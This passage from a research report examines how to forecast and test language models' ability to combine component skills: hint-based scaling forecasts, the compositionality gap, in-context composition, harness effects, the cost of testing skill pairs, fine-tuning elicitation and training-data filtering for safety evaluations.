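C is the logarithm of the model's size or training compute, F is a minimum score, and L and A are the lower and upper ends of the curve. The ratio of β₂ to β₁ shows how much extra scale has the same effect as a given amount of help. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 6, showing another third of the solution helps as much as using ten times as much compute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a large model working without help.

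The formula, fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ calculations, predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ to within 3 points. The true score was 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models predicted a score 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

These comparisons favour the new method somewhat. The main results leave out cases where every model already scored above zero, and an ordinary curve should do better in those cases. The best forecasts also needed several training runs for each model size. With one run per size in most cases, the average error on the GSM8K forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

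| Method | Held back from the fit | Error | Error of a simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | Later scores on 66 tasks | 1.99% | 3.56% |
| Patel and colleagues | Final scores of one model | 2.4 points | 5.5 to 5.9 points |
| Zhang, Jin and colleagues | Models from the next period | 2.2 points (share of models) | 3.6 points |
| Van Adrichem and colleagues | The largest model in each family | 4.3 points (median) | 21 points |

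The rows use different tasks and measures of error, so they don't rank the methods.

### What the forecasts have not been tested on

None of these studies scored two component skills separately, confirmed that the training data lacked their combination, and then forecast the combined score. Some of their benchmarks, such as GSM8K, do require several skills. A good forecast on GSM8K shows that scores on such problems can follow a trend when the models have trained on many similar problems.

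Hints could be adapted to test combinations directly. A researcher could give small models the result of task A and ask them to do task B, then give them less and less of that result. If the models could do A alone and did well on B with the full result, but failed when they had to work out the result themselves, they would lack the ability to combine the two tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest a similar extension to agents, in which a hint replays part of a successful attempt and the model finishes it. They haven't tried this, and they tested no safety evaluations.

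Changing the training data is a more basic obstacle. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that even models with 4 million parameters follow regular laws if researchers tune them thoroughly. They saw no law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings per model size, but found an accurate one with 256. However, forecasts from separate samples of the same small runs diverged when extended far beyond the data.

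Lourie, Cho and colleagues assume that models with equal loss have the same abilities, which they say holds only if the pretraining data stay the same. Training on A and then on B changes the data, so we can no longer infer what the model can do from its loss. Even with identical data the link is imperfect, since some copies of a model can learn a task while others with similar losses don't.

### The compositionality gap

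Once a model exists, a tester can compare its answers to a combined question with its answers to the parts. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong among those whose parts it answers correctly:

gap = 1 − P(whole correct | every part correct).

If a model answers both parts of 80 questions correctly but gets only 48 of those 80 combined questions right, the gap is 40%. Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022, using GPT-3 models and questions that needed two facts. Unlike the product rule, it compares answers question by question, so a model doesn't look bad at combining facts when it only knows one fact for some questions and the other fact for others.

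*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap again with tasks such as naming the Spanish word for a word's opposite, or the birth year of a book's author. Each prompt contained ten solved examples of the task. The table gives the results for four tasks with 100 questions each.

| Weaker model | Gap | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% | Llama 3, 405 billion | 39% |
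| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% | OLMo 2, 32 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | o4-mini, which reasons first | 18% |

Larger models did better, but Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters did not improve on the 70-billion version. Reasoning before answering helped a lot in one pair of models and less in the other. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones.

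Other recent studies have also found a gap between knowing facts and combining them. In a multilingual test, *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models failed up to 18% of two-step questions despite answering both parts correctly. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a much larger gap for questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" Ordinary models got 97% of the separate facts right for a held-out group of people, but rarely combined them even when they knew both. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* notes that such failures vary between domains, so a gap measured on birthdays may be a poor predictor of the gap in programming.

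Part of a gap can come from unreliable answers to the parts. Suppose a model gets each part of every two-part question right 90% of the time. Even when it has answered both parts correctly on their own, it would get only 81% of the combined questions right, a gap of 19% with no weakness in combining. Asking each part several times would show how much of the gap this explains.

A correct combined answer doesn't prove that the model combined anything. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside Llama 3 for the intermediate answer. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in its internal state before the Spanish word. But when it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director. The model may have learned a direct link from the film to the year. A test that counts such answers as combinations would overestimate how well the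 model can handle a new pair of facts.

### Skills shown only in the prompt

A user can also teach a model two small skills in a prompt and ask for both at once. Xu, Shi and Liang (2024) did this with invented rules for symbols in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* An asterisk before a word told the model to write it in capitals, and brackets around two words told it to swap them. The examples in the prompt showed each rule alone, and the question used both.

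| Combined task | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 13B | Llama 2, 70B | 70B, shown combined examples instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize a word and add one to a number beside it | 74% | 69% | 97% | 100% |
| Capitalize two words and swap them | 7% | 1% | 37% | 100% |
| Add two numbers written as words and capitalize the answer | 3% | 23% | 44% | 100% |

The largest model was almost perfect at each separate skill. It also did well in the first row, where each skill applied to a different part of the input. In the other two tasks, both skills apply to the same words, and the model needed to see combined examples. Small models trained from scratch showed the same division. They could combine operations in a single pass when neither depended on the other's result.

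Showing a model more examples of the separate skills can make it worse at combining them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested 12 open models on nine combined tasks. When they raised the number of examples per skill from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of Llama-13B fell by 7.5%, and most of the other models declined too. Adding examples of the combined tasks helped.

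The models seemed to match each question to the examples that looked most like it, mainly by their symbols, and then apply only the skill those examples showed. As examples of one skill became more common in the prompt, the models used that skill alone more often. Writing out the steps in the combined examples didn't reliably help, because a model could still use a skill at the wrong step. Liu, Xu and colleagues got better results by rewriting the single-skill examples as incomplete versions of the combined task, with the missing steps marked.

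A tester who demonstrates each skill could therefore measure a lower score than one who gives fewer examples. Trying several kinds of prompt and reporting the best result is safer.

### Software that supplies the combination

Most people now use language models through a harness, the software that decides what text the model sees, runs its tools and passes results along. A harness can combine skills itself by sending one part of a problem to the model, storing the answer, and including it in the next request. This made a large difference in the digit puzzles described earlier.

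In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied a harness called a Recursive Language Model. It keeps a long document outside the model's prompt, and the model writes short programs that split the document and send the pieces to fresh copies of itself. Each copy is given a small, familiar problem even if the whole task is new.

One experiment used RL to train a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the harness, scores on the long tasks rose closely in step with scores on the short ones. Without it, the model learned the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. In another test, a model trained to find texts with a similar writing style also got better at finding similar mathematics problems.

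The benefit was smaller when the new tasks needed a different way of splitting the work. On eight harder benchmarks, the same kind of training raised the Qwen model's average score by 7 points and a stronger model's by 2.4.

In a further experiment, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained a 27-billion-parameter model to use the harness on artificial problems. They then selected 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and put them in random sequences of four. A correct answer unlocked the next task, and the model had two attempts at each. By the product rule, it should have completed at least 90% of the sequences.

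| Version of the trained model | Completed all four tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harness | 55.2% |
| Told to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy | 47.2% |
| Trained to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy | 77.5% |

The model evidently became less reliable as its record of earlier work grew, and passing the remaining tasks to a fresh copy partly reduced this problem. The 97.5% is probably a little too high because some of the selected tasks will have been lucky successes. The tasks also depended on one another only through the lock, so this experiment tests whether a system can keep several solutions separate more than whether it can use one result in the next step.

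Testing a model's safety alone doesn't show what it can do in a harness. A developer may find that a model can't combine two skills on its own, release it, and then see a user's software combine them without further training. Safety tests should therefore include the best harness that a capable user could plausibly build.

### Too many combinations to test

If a model has 100 skills, there are

100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs and 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 triples.

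A set of 100 skills contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, or 9,900 and 970,200 if the order of the skills matters. Testing every pair is feasible for short questions that a program can mark, but not for long tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at AISI's simulated network attacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. One attempt at a task of that length for each of the 4,950 pairs would cost about $15 million to $25 million.

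Hints might reduce the number of attempts needed. When van Adrichem and colleagues compared models with nearly equal scores, one attempt per problem with a hint ranked them about as accurately as five or six without. They tested this only on short questions, though, and a good ranking doesn't show whether any of the models can complete the task without help.

Random sampling is another way to save money, and Skill-Mix uses it to choose which writing skills to combine. It works well for estimating how often a model combines skills in general, but it is likely to miss a rare, serious combination. Suppose a tester picks 300 of the 4,950 pairs at random, and the test never misses an ability. If the model can do 50 dangerous pairs, the sample will include at least one of them 96% of the time. With ten such pairs, the chance falls to 47%, and with one it falls to 6%.

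The alternative is to start from a possible harm, list the skills it needs, and test those together. AISI's network attack tests do this for hacking, and they can reveal an ability regardless of what training produced it. Such tests measured Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill, which Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained. But this approach only covers threats that people think of. Even in the simple record-editing tasks described earlier, a team with only two skills to consider wrongly predicted which one would drop out.

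A developer can split its testing budget between the two methods, spending most of it on known threats and the rest on random pairs. The random pairs would give an estimate of how readily the model combines skills overall. If that estimate rises sharply between two versions, the developer has reason to retest combinations that the earlier version failed.

### Testing after practice

A model that fails a combined task may need only a better prompt or a little practice, as happened with the capitalizing and swapping task and with Yin and colleagues' letter puzzles. Testers who want to know the most a model could do should therefore repeat their tests after light fine-tuning.

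Fine-tuning can teach a model to combine skills, so success afterwards doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. A few practice chains, for example, taught Ramesh and colleagues' small transformer to combine functions. A tester can reduce this doubt by fine-tuning on some pairs of skills and testing on others, or by fine-tuning an earlier version of the model in the same way. If the earlier version improved just as much, the fine-tuning would account for most of the result.

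For some decisions, it matters little whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates it. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so its developer needs to know what it can do after a small amount of fine-tuning. For a model that users can only prompt, success after fine-tuning is better understood as a warning about later versions.

If a model fails a test even after fine-tuning, that is reassuring but not conclusive, because longer RL training could still produce the ability. The tester would have to report how much practice the model had and how many attempts it made.

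### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of a model. In the four-stage experiment with Qwen3-8B, a developer who tested search only after the third stage would have badly underestimated the final model.

Retesting every combination after each training stage multiplies the number of tests. If a stage adds one skill to 99 others, the developer could test just the 99 pairs that include the new skill, which are 2% of all pairs. But a stage can also change how well a model combines its old skills, as practice with string functions did for the number game Countdown. So the developer should also retest a sample of the old pairs, especially those that involve a known threat.

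A rule that requires new tests only after a large increase in training compute would miss many of these changes. About 14,000 short texts were enough to make Llama 2 much better at combining writing skills. A new harness can have a large effect without any training. It makes more sense to repeat tests whenever a developer adds a skill, trains a model to combine skills, or gives it new tools, even if each change seems small.

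### Leaving one skill out

A developer could also try to prevent a combination by removing the training data for one component. If a dangerous task needs both A and B, a model that never learns A should fail it, however well it combines other skills. Results from small experiments are encouraging. Practice at chaining didn't help with Countdown unless the model had learned the game's basics, and the threshold in Okawa and colleagues' image experiments suggests that a filter might not have to remove every example.

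Many component skills are too useful to filter out of the training data. Finding flaws in software requires understanding code, so a developer who removed all code to prevent a model from attacking software would also lose its ability to help with programming. Filtering is more practical when a dangerous task depends on narrow knowledge that few other tasks use.

A model may also reconstruct what the filter removed, much as GPT-3.5 identified Paris from distances alone. A user can also supply the missing component through a prompt, a tool or fine-tuning, and the model can then use its general skill at combining again.

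To test a filter, a developer could train two small models that differ only in whether their data include A, then teach A to the filtered model and count the examples it needs before it can do the combined task. If it needs only a few, the filter offers little protection against someone who can fine-tune the model. A larger model might need fewer examples, so the developer would have to repeat the test at several sizes and again on the finished model.
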